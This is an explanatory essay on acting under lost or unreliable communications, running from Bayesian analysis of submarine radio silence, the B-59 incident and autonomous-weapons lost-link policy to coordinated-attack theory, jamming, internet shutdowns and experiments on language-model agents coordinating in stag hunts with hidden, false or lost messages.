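Suppose a submarine's captain puts the probability that war has broken out at 0.001. If it has, the submarine will hear nothing from headquarters with probability 0.9. In peacetime, a fault or bad weather will silence the radio with probability 0.02. By Bayes' rule, the probability of war after a silence is

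(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 0.0009 / 0.02088 ≈ 0.043.

War is now 43 times as likely as before, but the probability is only about 4%. In a million such cases, war would cause 900 silences and something harmless would cause 19,980.

The answer is very sensitive to the circumstances. Here is what happens when one thing changes at a time:

| Circumstances | Probability of war after silence |
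|---|---|
| As above | 4% |
| A crisis has already raised the probability of war to 0.1 | 83% |
| The silence has gone on so long that a peacetime fault would explain it with probability only 0.0005 | 64% |
| A second radio channel, which fails independently and at the same rates, is silent too | 67% |
| The submarine is too deep to receive anything, in war or peace | 0.1% |

The second channel helps only if it is independent of the first. If both use the same aerial and it breaks, the unit learns nothing more from silence on the second channel. Headquarters can make silence more informative by broadcasting on a fixed schedule, so that the unit notices a missed message.

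At a 4% probability of war, the captain should strike only if failing to strike in wartime would be more than about 22 times as bad as striking in peacetime. That seems implausible for a nuclear weapon. A hidden submarine can usually also wait and listen again, which would do less harm than either mistake.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. A few days earlier, Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining this signal, but the submarine captains never received it, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

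Accounts of what followed differ. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and was exhausted by the heat and the explosions. In Orlov's account, Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be on board. Then the submarine surfaced. Some other Soviet submarine officers have doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order.

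Arkhipov himself said in a 1997 talk that the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low overhead, firing near it and dropping flares. Savitsky thought they were attacking and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo, but Arkhipov realized that the Americans were signalling, and the order went no further.

The accounts also disagree about the rule for firing. In the popular version, three officers had to consent and only Arkhipov refused. The formal procedure seems to have required an order from Moscow, but some officers remembered an admiral telling the captains before they sailed that they could fire if an attack made a hole in the hull. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya compares several of these recollections in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005). The men were recalling a frightening day decades later,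 so no single version is strong evidence, including the one in which Arkhipov's vote prevented a nuclear war.

If Orlov is right, Savitsky gave the silence too much weight. A deeply submerged submarine hears nothing from Moscow whether or not there is a war (see the last row of the table). The explosions were better evidence of war, but they seemed more alarming than they should have because the notice had been lost. A captain who had read it would have expected small explosions in peacetime too.

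### Orders written in advance

Each of Britain's four missile submarines carries a safe holding a handwritten letter from the prime minister to the commander, with instructions for use if an attack has destroyed the British government. Each new prime minister writes a new set of letters, and officials destroy them unopened when that prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander and putting the submarine under an ally's command.

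These "letters of last resort" set out what London would want, but the commander needs another way to find out whether London is still there. Hennessy reports that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. This check is useful because a fault at a naval transmitter is unlikely to silence a civilian station as well. But a fault in the submarine's own receiver could silence both, so the crew would have to rule that out first.

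The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that checked for direct evidence of an attack. It entered service in 1985 and was meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with people who had worked on it. The leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. A small crew of officers in a deep bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with the leadership and for readings of light, radiation and ground shock that indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both occurred, the crew could launch special rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

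In Hoffman's account, the Soviet Union built a version of Perimeter that left the final step to the officers in the bunker. The designers had also considered a fully automatic version, which is how Western writers have sometimes described the system. How much the officers could decide for themselves is less clear. If their instructions were simply to launch once the conditions were met, they would have been a check on faulty equipment more than on the policy.

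Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning of incoming missiles could switch the system on and wait, instead of having to fire at once or risk never being able to fire. This is a good argument, because Perimeter removed one reason to strike when in doubt. But it depends on the silence and the sensor readings being separate evidence, and an accidental nuclear explosion near a communications centre could have produced both.

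### Fighting on after peace

The opposite failure happens when a unit's last order was to fight. If it hears nothing more, it keeps fighting, even if the war has ended.

New Orleans is the usual example, although Britain and the United States were still at war when the battle was fought. British troops attacked the city on 8 January 1815 and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. Negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, and the Prince Regent had ratified it for Britain on 27 December. But the treaty would end hostilities only when both sides had ratified it, and it didn't reach Washington until 14 February. The Senate approved it on the 16th, President Madison ratified it the same day, and the two governments exchanged ratifications on the 17th.

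Faster news of the signing at Ghent would not have obliged either army to stop. In October 1814 Lord Bathurst, the British minister responsible for the war, wrote to the British commander, Sir Edward Pakenham, that he might hear of a signed treaty during the campaign. Pakenham was to keep fighting until he had official word that the president had ratified it. Bathurst chose to risk some pointless deaths rather than halt the campaign for a treaty the Americans might refuse to ratify.

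The treaty also allowed for slow news at sea. Ships captured off most of the North American coast had to be returned only if they were taken more than 12 days after ratification. In the most distant waters, the limit was 120 days. Even 120 days was not always enough. On 30 June 1815, 133 days after the exchange of ratifications, the American sloop *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a small British warship of the East India Company, near Java. The British commander told the Americans that the war was over. The American captain, Lewis Warrington, suspected a trick to gain time, demanded that the *Nautilus* lower its flag, and opened fire when its commander refused. Warrington released the ship after he learned that the war had ended.

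Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, held out for much longer. He arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to fight as a guerrilla and never to kill himself, and he did not surrender until March 1974. In 1945 he and his companions found leaflets announcing that the war had ended, but he explains in his memoir, *No Surrender* (1974), that they took them for enemy forgeries. He later dismissed newspapers and messages from his family in much the same way. He even took signs of Japan's prosperity as evidence that it had not lost, because he had expected the Japanese to fight to the last person.

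Onoda's reasoning was not wholly irrational, given his initial beliefs. Suppose he thought there was a 1% chance that the war was over, that he would certainly find leaflets if it was, and that there was an 80% chance the enemy would drop fake ones if it wasn't. Finding a leaflet should then have raised his estimate that the war was over to only about 1.25%. More leaflets would hardly have raised it further, since an enemy who forged one would forge thousands. His mistake was probably to spend 29 years explaining away different kinds of evidence from different people, which together would have been extraordinarily hard to fake. According to most accounts, he and his companions killed about 30 islanders.

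A Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda in February 1974. Onoda told him he would stop fighting only on the orders of a superior officer. The Japanese government located Onoda's former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who flew to Lubang and read out the order on 9 March. A prearranged password or an order with an expiry date might have ended Onoda's war in 1945.

### Choosing a default

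Before contact is lost, headquarters can tell a unit what to do in a silence. It has three basic choices:

| Rule during a silence | Main error it risks |
|---|---|
| Hold fire without orders | The unit does nothing after an enemy has destroyed headquarters |
| Act without orders | The unit attacks because a radio broke, or fights on after peace |
| Act only if several people on the spot agree | One mistaken doubter blocks a necessary action, or everyone makes the same mistake |

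If an enemy knows before a war that the unit will never act without orders, destroying headquarters first also becomes more attractive. The secrecy of the British letters reduces this temptation, because an enemy can't count on any of them containing an order to hold fire.

Requiring officers to agree makes them less likely to act by mistake but more likely to fail to act when they should. Suppose each of three officers judges the situation independently and is wrong 10% of the time. If all three must agree, they will act by mistake in only 0.1% of peacetime silences, but they will fail to act in 27% of real wars. If two of the three are enough, each error happens 2.8% of the time. For a nuclear torpedo the stricter rule is surely better, because firing by mistake is so much worse than failing to fire in a real war.

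These figures assume that the officers make mistakes independently. Three men in the same overheated submarine, listening to the same explosions and missing the same notice, are likely to make the same mistake. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone with different information or in a different state of mind. B-59 apparently had such a person in the brigade's chief of staff, but only because he had sailed on that submarine and not on one of the other three.

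### Weapons that lose their link

The same choice now arises for machines. A remotely piloted aircraft loses its pilot when it loses its radio link, which an enemy can jam. This vulnerability is one of the main military arguments for weapons that find their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that such weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems might not be able to. War on the Rocks calls them increasingly critical as American forces prepare for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

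The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The original 2012 version explicitly covered lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. Such a weapon on an unmanned platform was not to select and engage new targets by itself if communications failed or deteriorated. This amounts to "hold fire without orders", with an exception for orders already received.

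The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, has no separate clause about lost links. It still restricts semi-autonomous weapons in much the same way, because it defines them as engaging only targets that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile can therefore finish its attack after contact is lost. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would have an autonomous mode and fall under the stricter rules for autonomous weapons.

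By definition, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further help once someone has activated it. Those rules allow it to continue after it loses contact, provided it can complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only break off. The limit on area is one of the 2023 additions that Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed in an otherwise critical review.

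The default therefore depends on how tightly commanders set the limits. A weapon that may attack radar stations in one valley for 20 minutes can't keep fighting long after a war ends, as Onoda did. But one that patrols a whole sea for a month might be out of contact when a ceasefire begins. Commanders could also allow a weapon to attack only while its link works, but the directive does not require this.

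Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are an intermediate category. They choose their own targets, but their design must let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Some defensive weapons in this category are exempt from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons go through. If the link fails, the operator can no longer provide the supervision that justified the exemption. The directive lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure and requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, but specifies that this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

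Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement for urgent military need. The requirement resembles the rule that several people must agree, but the officials give their approval long before contact is lost and know nothing about the particular situation.

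The 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service updated its summary in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days later, to issue an update and called for a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for updating the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A revised text may since have replaced the 2023 rules.

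Other governments' policies tend to be more general. The Cove, an Australian Army site, cites Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies what a weapon should do when it loses its communications link.

Xiaodon Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would go further. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would rule out an American version of the fully automatic Perimeter. The draft largely follows an earlier bill by two Democratic senators, and it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass it.

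Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would also require the department to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys. Because nobody can monitor a weapon that has stopped transmitting, a strict reading would make a lost link a reason to stop, which would remove much of the advantage the military hopes to gain from autonomy. A looser reading might require monitoring only while the link works.

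## What can a third party achieve by interfering with the channel?

A jammer who wants to cut a drone off from its pilot has to block nearly everything the pilot sends, but an outsider who only wants to keep two parties from acting together may need to do much less. For example, two generals can't guarantee agreement if the enemy is able to capture one messenger a day, even if it never captures any.

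### Seven enemies

Emmanuel Godard and Eloi Perdereau compare seven enemies in *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem*. Two generals, White and Black, each send a messenger to the other every day, and they know what kind of enemy they face:

| What the enemy can do | Days the generals need |
|---|---|
| Capture nobody | 1 |
| Capture White's messengers only | 1 |
| Capture Black's messengers only | 1 |
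| Capture one general's messengers, and after the first capture catch all that follow | 2 |
| Capture any of one general's messengers, thanks to a spy in that army | 2 |
| Capture at most one messenger a day, from either army | Agreement is impossible |
| Capture any messenger | Agreement is impossible |

The generals' task here is consensus, much like the looser task Alice and Bob had on the random channel. Each general initially favours attacking or retreating, and both must eventually make the same decision, though not necessarily on the same day. If they agree at the start, they must keep to that choice even if they never hear from each other, whereas in coordinated attack a general who hears nothing stays in camp.

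If only White's messengers are at risk, both generals can adopt Black's preference on the first day. A spy in one of the armies is harder to handle, because the generals don't know which army it is. On the second day, each reports whether the other's first messenger arrived. A general who gets no report knows that the spy is in the other army, so his own messengers are safe and his first one must have arrived. Both generals then know which first messengers got through. They adopt White's preference if White's first messenger arrived, and Black's otherwise.

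Two days are also enough for coordinated attack against this enemy. The generals attack only if both are ready and both first messengers arrived.

### One messenger a day

An enemy that can't watch both armies at once lets at least one messenger through every day, but the generals still can't guarantee that they'll agree. On the first day, either one messenger arrives or both do, which gives the same chain of three cases that Alice and Bob faced when at least one message got through. Each further day splits every case into three, so there are 3ʳ cases after r days. Godard and Perdereau show that the cases always form a single line, in which each case looks the same as the next to one of the generals. At one end, White has never heard from Black and must follow his own preference, in case Black shares it. At the other end, Black must follow his own preference for the same reason.

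If White favours attacking and Black favours retreating, the generals attack at one end of the line and retreat at the other, so they must disagree somewhere in between. Waiting longer only lengthens the line. Godard and Perdereau prove that agreement is impossible even without a deadline.

They also work out which enemies the generals can beat, considering only enemies that never capture both messengers on the same day. A pattern is an endless day-by-day record of which messengers arrive. The generals can usually agree if they can rule out at least one pattern. The exception is a pattern that one general could never tell apart from another, because only the other general noticed the difference and none of that general's later messengers arrive. Ruling out one of these two patterns helps only if the generals can also rule out the other.

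Godard and Perdereau represent the patterns as points on a line, with two patterns sharing a point if one general could never tell them apart. Agreement is possible exactly when the line has a gap. The generals wait until they know which side of the gap the pattern is on, then adopt White's preference for one side and Black's for the other.

If the enemy is certain to capture a messenger sooner or later, the generals can rule out the case in which every messenger arrives, and so they can agree. Agreement is harder if the enemy may capture nobody, so a third party that wants to prevent it should keep every possibility open, including doing nothing.

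### Interference that never happens

In the electronic mail game, players who accept risks are vulnerable to a bluff too. Suppose they have always trusted their link completely, and so coordinate on the risky action B whenever the state is b. An outsider then convinces both of them, publicly, that a few messages will go missing. Rubinstein's proof works for any loss rate above zero. If player 1 chooses A in state a, both players now choose A whatever their screens show, and the outsider hasn't stopped a single message. (The confirmations would go on forever if none went missing, so something else, such as a power cut, would have to end them.)

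The threat of interference can be vague, because players who don't know the loss rate will still doubt that their last message arrived. A vague threat is also hard to disprove. Halpern points out that the chance of a message arriving is often hard to determine in real systems, for example when a network is congested.

A threat to interfere with the channel can prevent coordination only if both players hear it. If only player 1 hears it, and she knows that player 2 still trusts the link and will choose B after one message, a single reply is enough to reassure her. The players must also think that the channel is about equally unreliable in both directions, since otherwise they may still coordinate.

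Bluffing is much less effective against players who send one unconfirmed message. The outsider would have to convince player 1 that more than a third of messages are lost, because at lower loss rates she still gains by choosing B. The easiest defence against a bluff may therefore be to stop confirming messages. Ordinary people may also be harder to deter than the model suggests, since the subjects in Camerer's experiment were at first willing to act after a limited number of messages.

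### Blocking, delaying, forging and adding

To block a particular radio message, an interferer has to act while the message is being sent. *Air Dominance in Sensor Networks* (2013) describes "guardian" devices that check messages during transmission and block suspicious ones with a short burst of interference. One wrong symbol is enough to make the receiver discard the message. The guardians protect a network from intruders, but an attacker could use the same method.

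Delaying a message until after the time to act does as much harm as blocking it, but generals who share a clock can allow for a delay if they know the longest it can be.

Forging messages is more dangerous than blocking them. If the generals never risk a lone attack, blocked messages will at worst keep them in camp, but a forged order could send one out to fight alone. *Surveillance and Intervention of Infrastructure-Free Mobile Communications* (2016) considers how authorities could disrupt, disable or spoof the links between malicious users. Deceiving the most important member of a group can be enough to mislead the others. But the interference may also harm lawful users on the same frequencies.

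Adding messages can do harm even if they are all true. An outsider who switched on endless automatic confirmations could stop players who had relied on a single e-mail from ever choosing B together.

Most real interferers have limited power. Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport (2006), in *Of Malicious Motes and Suspicious Sensors*, imagine that Alice and Bob want to exchange a value by radio while a tiny device, Collin, tries to stop them. Collin can destroy their messages or drown them out with false ones by broadcasting at the same time. He can broadcast only β times, but Alice and Bob don't know β and can't tell his messages from each other's.

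With β broadcasts, Collin can delay Alice and Bob by about 2β rounds, so 1,000 broadcasts can delay them by about 2,000 rounds. This is added to the time they would need without him, which grows with the number of bits in the value. In the 2008 journal version, Gilbert and colleagues call the ratio of rounds delayed to broadcasts the "jamming gain". It was above 1 for every task they studied, including electing a leader, because an attacker who exploits what messages mean in a protocol can do more damage than one who just makes noise. Alice and Bob succeed once Collin runs out of broadcasts, but that may be too late for generals who must act at dawn.

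### Provoking a war

An outsider can also cause trouble by speaking openly to both sides. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add an extremist to their model of two countries that don't know each other's motives. He lives in country A, knows how reluctant its leader is to attack, and can only make public statements. Everyone knows that he wants A to attack and country B to hold back.

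For example, suppose each leader has a private cost of attacking, spread evenly between 0 and 10. A country gains 1, before paying this cost, if it attacks alone, and loses 6 if the other attacks while it holds back. These are the outcomes:

| | Without the extremist | With the extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 64% | 46% |
| One attacks | 32% | 38% |
| Both attack | 4% | 16% |

The extremist makes a provocative statement only when A's leader has a cost of attacking between about 2.2 and 4. Such a leader would hold back if B seemed peaceful, but will attack if B seems likely to. The statement therefore leads B's leader to expect an attack, and he attacks too unless his own cost is above 6. A's leader anticipates this response and so attacks.

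The extremist's silence also does harm. It shows that A's leader is not one of these waverers, and the other leaders A might have are more likely to attack. B therefore attacks 23% of the time after a silence, compared with 20% if there were no extremist.

Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, however aggressive they are. In another equilibrium, they ignore him, but Baliga and Sjöström doubt that the leaders could simply agree to switch to it after a provocation. Each leader wants the other to hold back even if he doesn't plan to do so himself, so neither has much reason to believe the other's appeal for calm.

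These results depend on each side being more inclined to attack if it expects the other to. In a conflict like the game of chicken, the provocateur is powerless, but a pacifist can stage a peace rally in country A that makes its leader back down, and this encourages country B to be more aggressive.

### Spoiling a peace

Extremists may prefer violence to statements, particularly when moderates on the two sides are close to a settlement. After a bombing, the targeted side sees the attack but not how hard the other side's moderates tried to prevent it. In the game-theoretic model in *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002), such attacks are most likely to derail a peace process when the targeted side thinks the other side's moderates are strong.

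Bayes' rule helps explain this result. Suppose the targeted side thinks there is an even chance that the moderates are sincere, that sincere moderates try to stop every attack, and that insincere ones never do. If the moderates are strong enough to stop 90% of attacks when they try, a single successful attack reduces the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 9%. If they can stop only 20%, the probability falls to 44%.

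Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, give the example of Hamas's attacks during the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. They argue that the attacks were especially effective after Yasser Arafat's election victory in 1996, because he then seemed strong enough to stop them. They recommend, among other remedies, having outsiders monitor the settlement. This could work well if the monitors can see how hard the moderates are trying and both sides trust their reports.

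### Do shutdowns stop protests?

Governments sometimes cut a whole country's communications during protests. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, report that 26 of Africa's 54 states had deliberately disrupted digital communications by late June 2019. The official reasons include riots, disinformation, elections, terrorist attacks and cheating in national exams. Governments often also want to disrupt coordination among protesters, and a shutdown can hide abuses by security forces.

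In theory, a shutdown could either suppress protest or encourage it. If people will protest only when enough others do, cutting their links makes it harder for them to learn who else is willing. But everyone notices a shutdown at about the same time, so it can act like a public announcement that the government is worried.

Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that this made the unrest worse by drawing in people who had taken no interest in the protests, forcing more people to communicate face to face, and decentralizing the rebellion (quoted in Poynter, 2011). CBS News adds that people had to leave home to check on their families. Dunn concludes that the shutdown disproportionately hit apolitical Egyptians and failed to cut off the most politically engaged. But organizers had already called a mass protest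 for that day, so the crowds might have been just as large with the phones working.

Rydzak and colleagues compared shutdowns with daily records of protests in several African countries between 2017 and 2019 and found no strong or consistent effect. Protests that had been going on for some time usually surged or continued as before after a shutdown. In Ethiopia, peaceful demonstrations peaked on 29 November 2017, before the government cut off social media, and again on 19 December, in the middle of the shutdown.

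Sudan's government disrupted social media for 68 days starting in December 2018. Facebook's share of social media page views there fell from about 56% to below 10%, but protests against the government continued. An association of 17 professional unions coordinated some of the protests, and the army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. People who already belong to organizations may need the internet less to find out what others will do.

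These comparisons can't show what would have happened without a shutdown. Governments tend to cut communications when they expect trouble, so protests might have grown anyway. The evidence suggests that shutdowns don't reliably stop protests, but some may still make them smaller.

The evidence from Iran is even harder to interpret. The government imposed a nationwide shutdown on 8 January 2026 as protests intensified, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026) reports that it lasted several weeks. But security forces were also shooting protesters, according to a France 24 investigation described in The Levant Files' *Darkness and Defiance The Untold Reality Behind Iran’s Deadly Digital Blackout* (2026). People who stayed at home may have feared being killed, whatever they thought others would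 do.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence against blocking is to have several independent routes, but they help little if one interferer can close them all. During Iran's January internet shutdown, the satellite service Starlink was one of the few ways left to get online, but users reported heavy interference, and an Iranian official later said the state had disabled Starlink terminals.

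Wider use of satellite links could still make shutdowns more disruptive. According to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut internet access in a crisis and would have to cut electricity instead.

Extra routes provide a guarantee only if the enemy can't block all of them. One safe route in one direction is enough. If only White's messengers are at risk, for example, Black can tell White whether White's message arrived, and both can rely on the answer.

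Authentication with a digital signature or a secret code lets B check that an order came from A and that nobody has altered it. The order also needs a date or a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine one and send it again later. The generals have to arrange all this in advance, and anyone who steals the code can forge orders. Authentication doesn't stop an enemy from blocking messages. If the enemy chooses which messages to block, even the best randomized protocol can't reduce the worst-case risk of a lone attack below 1/R.

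A public channel can create common knowledge directly, as when both generals hear a loudspeaker and see each other hearing it. A radio broadcast is less useful, because neither general can be sure that the other's receiver was working. The enemy may also be listening. A provocateur can use a public channel too, because his statements work only if each leader knows that the other has heard them.

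## How do AI agents behave when messages between them fail?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests language models on the two generals' problem or the electronic mail game with lost messages. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) only proposes an experiment, which would test whether agents can approach common knowledge by talking about a key and a door. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) varies what each player knows about the other's knowledge, but its players can't send messages.

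In other experiments from 2025 and 2026, communication between models can fail. A message may get lost, arrive but be misunderstood, or arrive intact but be false. The two generals' problem includes only the first kind of failure.

### One word before the hunt

Several of the experiments use a stag hunt, a coordination game with a safe option. Four players choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, they get 10 points each. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

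*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a pilot study of this game with Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The mixed group never cooperated without communication. When each player could first broadcast a single non-binding word, the cooperation rate rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. GPT-4o and o1-preview went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

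We can learn little from this result about how the models handle doubt, because every message arrived and every player knew that it would. Compared with the safe hare, hunting the stag gains a player 7 points if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so an agent should hunt the stag if it is more than 30% sure that the other three will. Perfect reasoners could also do so after four broadcasts of "stag". Rubinstein's argument needs the loss, L, to be greater than the gain, M. Here L is 3 and M is 7, so the argument would fail in a two-player version of this game even if messages were lost.

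### When agents know that words are hidden

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, ran 720 trials of the four-player game with six model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some trials they hid part of the broadcast by arranging the agents in a ring, where each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages, or in a star, where one agent saw every message and the others saw only that agent's. The researchers told some groups about these limits but not others.

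These are the shares of rounds in which all four of the original models hunted the stag, from 20 five-round games per condition:

| | Everyone sees every word | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents told who sees what** | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| **Agents not told** | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The ring resembles Chwe's model of revolt, in which Ann can't tell whether Cal, on the far side, is willing to join. Even if all four agents say "stag", each misses one agent's message, so their willingness is not common knowledge. The same messages get through in the untold ring, so willingness isn't common knowledge there either, but those agents hunt the stag anyway, apparently because they see no sign that anyone has missed a message.

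Cooperation therefore depended more on what the agents believed about the channel than on what it delivered. An outsider can stop the players of the electronic mail game from coordinating just by convincing them that messages will go missing. In the untold ring, by contrast, the agents coordinated because they didn't know that messages were missing. They acted as if they had common knowledge, which works only as long as the messages they don't see are favourable. If one agent had announced "hare", the agent opposite would not have seen it and might have hunted the stag for nothing.

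The two sets of prompts also differed in ways unrelated to hidden messages. The prompt for the told agents added the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which was likely to make them suspicious. The prompt for the untold agents left out the number of players. That omission alone seems to matter, because all four agents hunted the stag in only 77% of rounds in the standard game, where the prompt gave the number and nothing was hidden. The fairest comparison is therefore along each row of the table. Hiding words still hurt coordination far more when agents knew about it, but the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing from the effect of the leading question.

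Once some of the told agents held back, the others had good reason to do the same. In the told ring, Mixtral and DeepSeek each hunted the stag less than 10% of the time. Llama and Qwen did so about 60% of the time and usually got nothing.

### Two reactions to betrayal

El Mir and colleagues also tested false messages. They replaced one agent with a fixed program that always said "stag" and always hunted a hare. This made it impossible for the group to succeed, but the other agents had to discover that for themselves. In the first round 98% of them hunted the stag, and in the second 43% did.

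The researchers called a model "defection-prone" if it switched to hare for the rest of the game in more than half of the trials in which another agent betrayed it, and "cooperation-persistent" otherwise. In the original group, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently in all their trials, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. The defection-prone models earned 2.42 points a round and the cooperation-persistent ones 0.45.

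One Qwen agent still reasoned that another player's repeated friendly words might show growing trust, even though that player had said "stag" and then hunted a hare all four times. GPT-4o sometimes made the opposite mistake of trusting too little, and hunted a hare in the first round. In one such trial, it suggested that differences in how the players had capitalized "stag" might signal uncertainty.

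A model's type can change with the conditions. GPT-4o switched permanently in every trial with four players but in fewer than half of the trials with five or six. The difference between the types also disappeared when the researchers hid messages without telling the agents.

### Reports that a program reverses

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied stag hunts with two, three or five players over one, two or four rounds. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in groups of identical copies. The agents spoke in turn and could see all earlier reports. A program secretly reversed some agents' choices, so "stag" became "hare", and had the model write a new justification to match.

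In the main setting, at least three of five agents had to hunt the stag. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when the program reversed one agent's choices, but only 12% of the time when it reversed four agents' choices. Even with four agents affected, the group's original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time, so the reversals themselves caused most of the drop. For example, if all five agents choose the stag and the program reverses three of them, only two actually hunt it, and the hunt fails however well the group has reasoned.

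The experiment shows how agents respond to discouraging reports more than how they cope with misleading ones, because the program reversed the speaker's action as well as its report. An agent that read "hare" was therefore right about what the speaker would do, though wrong about what it had chosen.

The agents' choices largely fit a simple threshold rule. With five players and a threshold of three, the rule is to hunt the stag if at least about 39% of the reports so far are "stag". Versions of this rule matched 83% to 85% of 2,852 choices across the settings, but only about 62% of Llama-3.1-8B's choices.

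In a smaller set of runs with three of the models, 61% of hunts succeeded in the first round and 72% in the fourth, so coordination did not steadily collapse over repeated rounds. Some games ended early, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same games and are weak evidence that the agents learned to cope. Reports chosen at random did less harm than reversed ones in the first two rounds, but by the third there was no difference.

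### Messages that get lost

The closest test of a lossy channel is a simulated battle in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026). In 900 episodes, four defenders guarded an area against two or four intruders. Every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one kind of team a commander assigned all the tasks, in another the defenders bid for tasks in an automatic auction, and in a third each defender chose its tasks alone.

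When messages got lost independently, no team's rate of letting intruders through changed by more than 2 percentage points. When the same average share of messages got lost in bursts, the commander's rate rose by 10 points. The auction team's rate changed by at most 5 points under any network condition. A likely explanation is that a later report soon makes up for one lost message, while a burst leaves the commander working from old information.

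However, the defenders' problem is easier than the generals'. If a lost message leads two defenders to chase the same intruder, they waste some effort, but neither faces disaster for acting without the other. They therefore have little reason to wait until each is sure what the other will do.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 29,000 times on 100 ordinary office, web and programming tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, and deliberately damaged some of the agents' messages. On administrative web tasks, losing the worker agent's final report reduced the success rate to zero in two of the three workflows. In the third, the deciding agent also received the same evidence by a second route, and the success rate stayed at 94% or higher.

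Across all kinds of damage, switching to the workflow with the second route rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs. Changing the model rescued less than 5%, which makes sense because a better model can't use evidence that never reaches it.

### Messages that arrive but don't inform

Lost messages tend to be noticeable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, almost every failure caused by a missing message produced an immediate warning, because the workflow was waiting for that message. But when a message arrived with some of its content missing, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. Altered content produced silent failures 26% of the time.

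Agents may also lose information after receiving it. A language model's context, the text it can take into account when it responds, is limited in size. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes simulations with up to 16,000 agents that dropped their oldest messages when the context was full. When an agent with a full context led 20 negotiations at once, 97% of the time it proposed options that others had already rejected. An acknowledgement would not have prevented this, because it proves that a message arrived but not that the recipient still has it.

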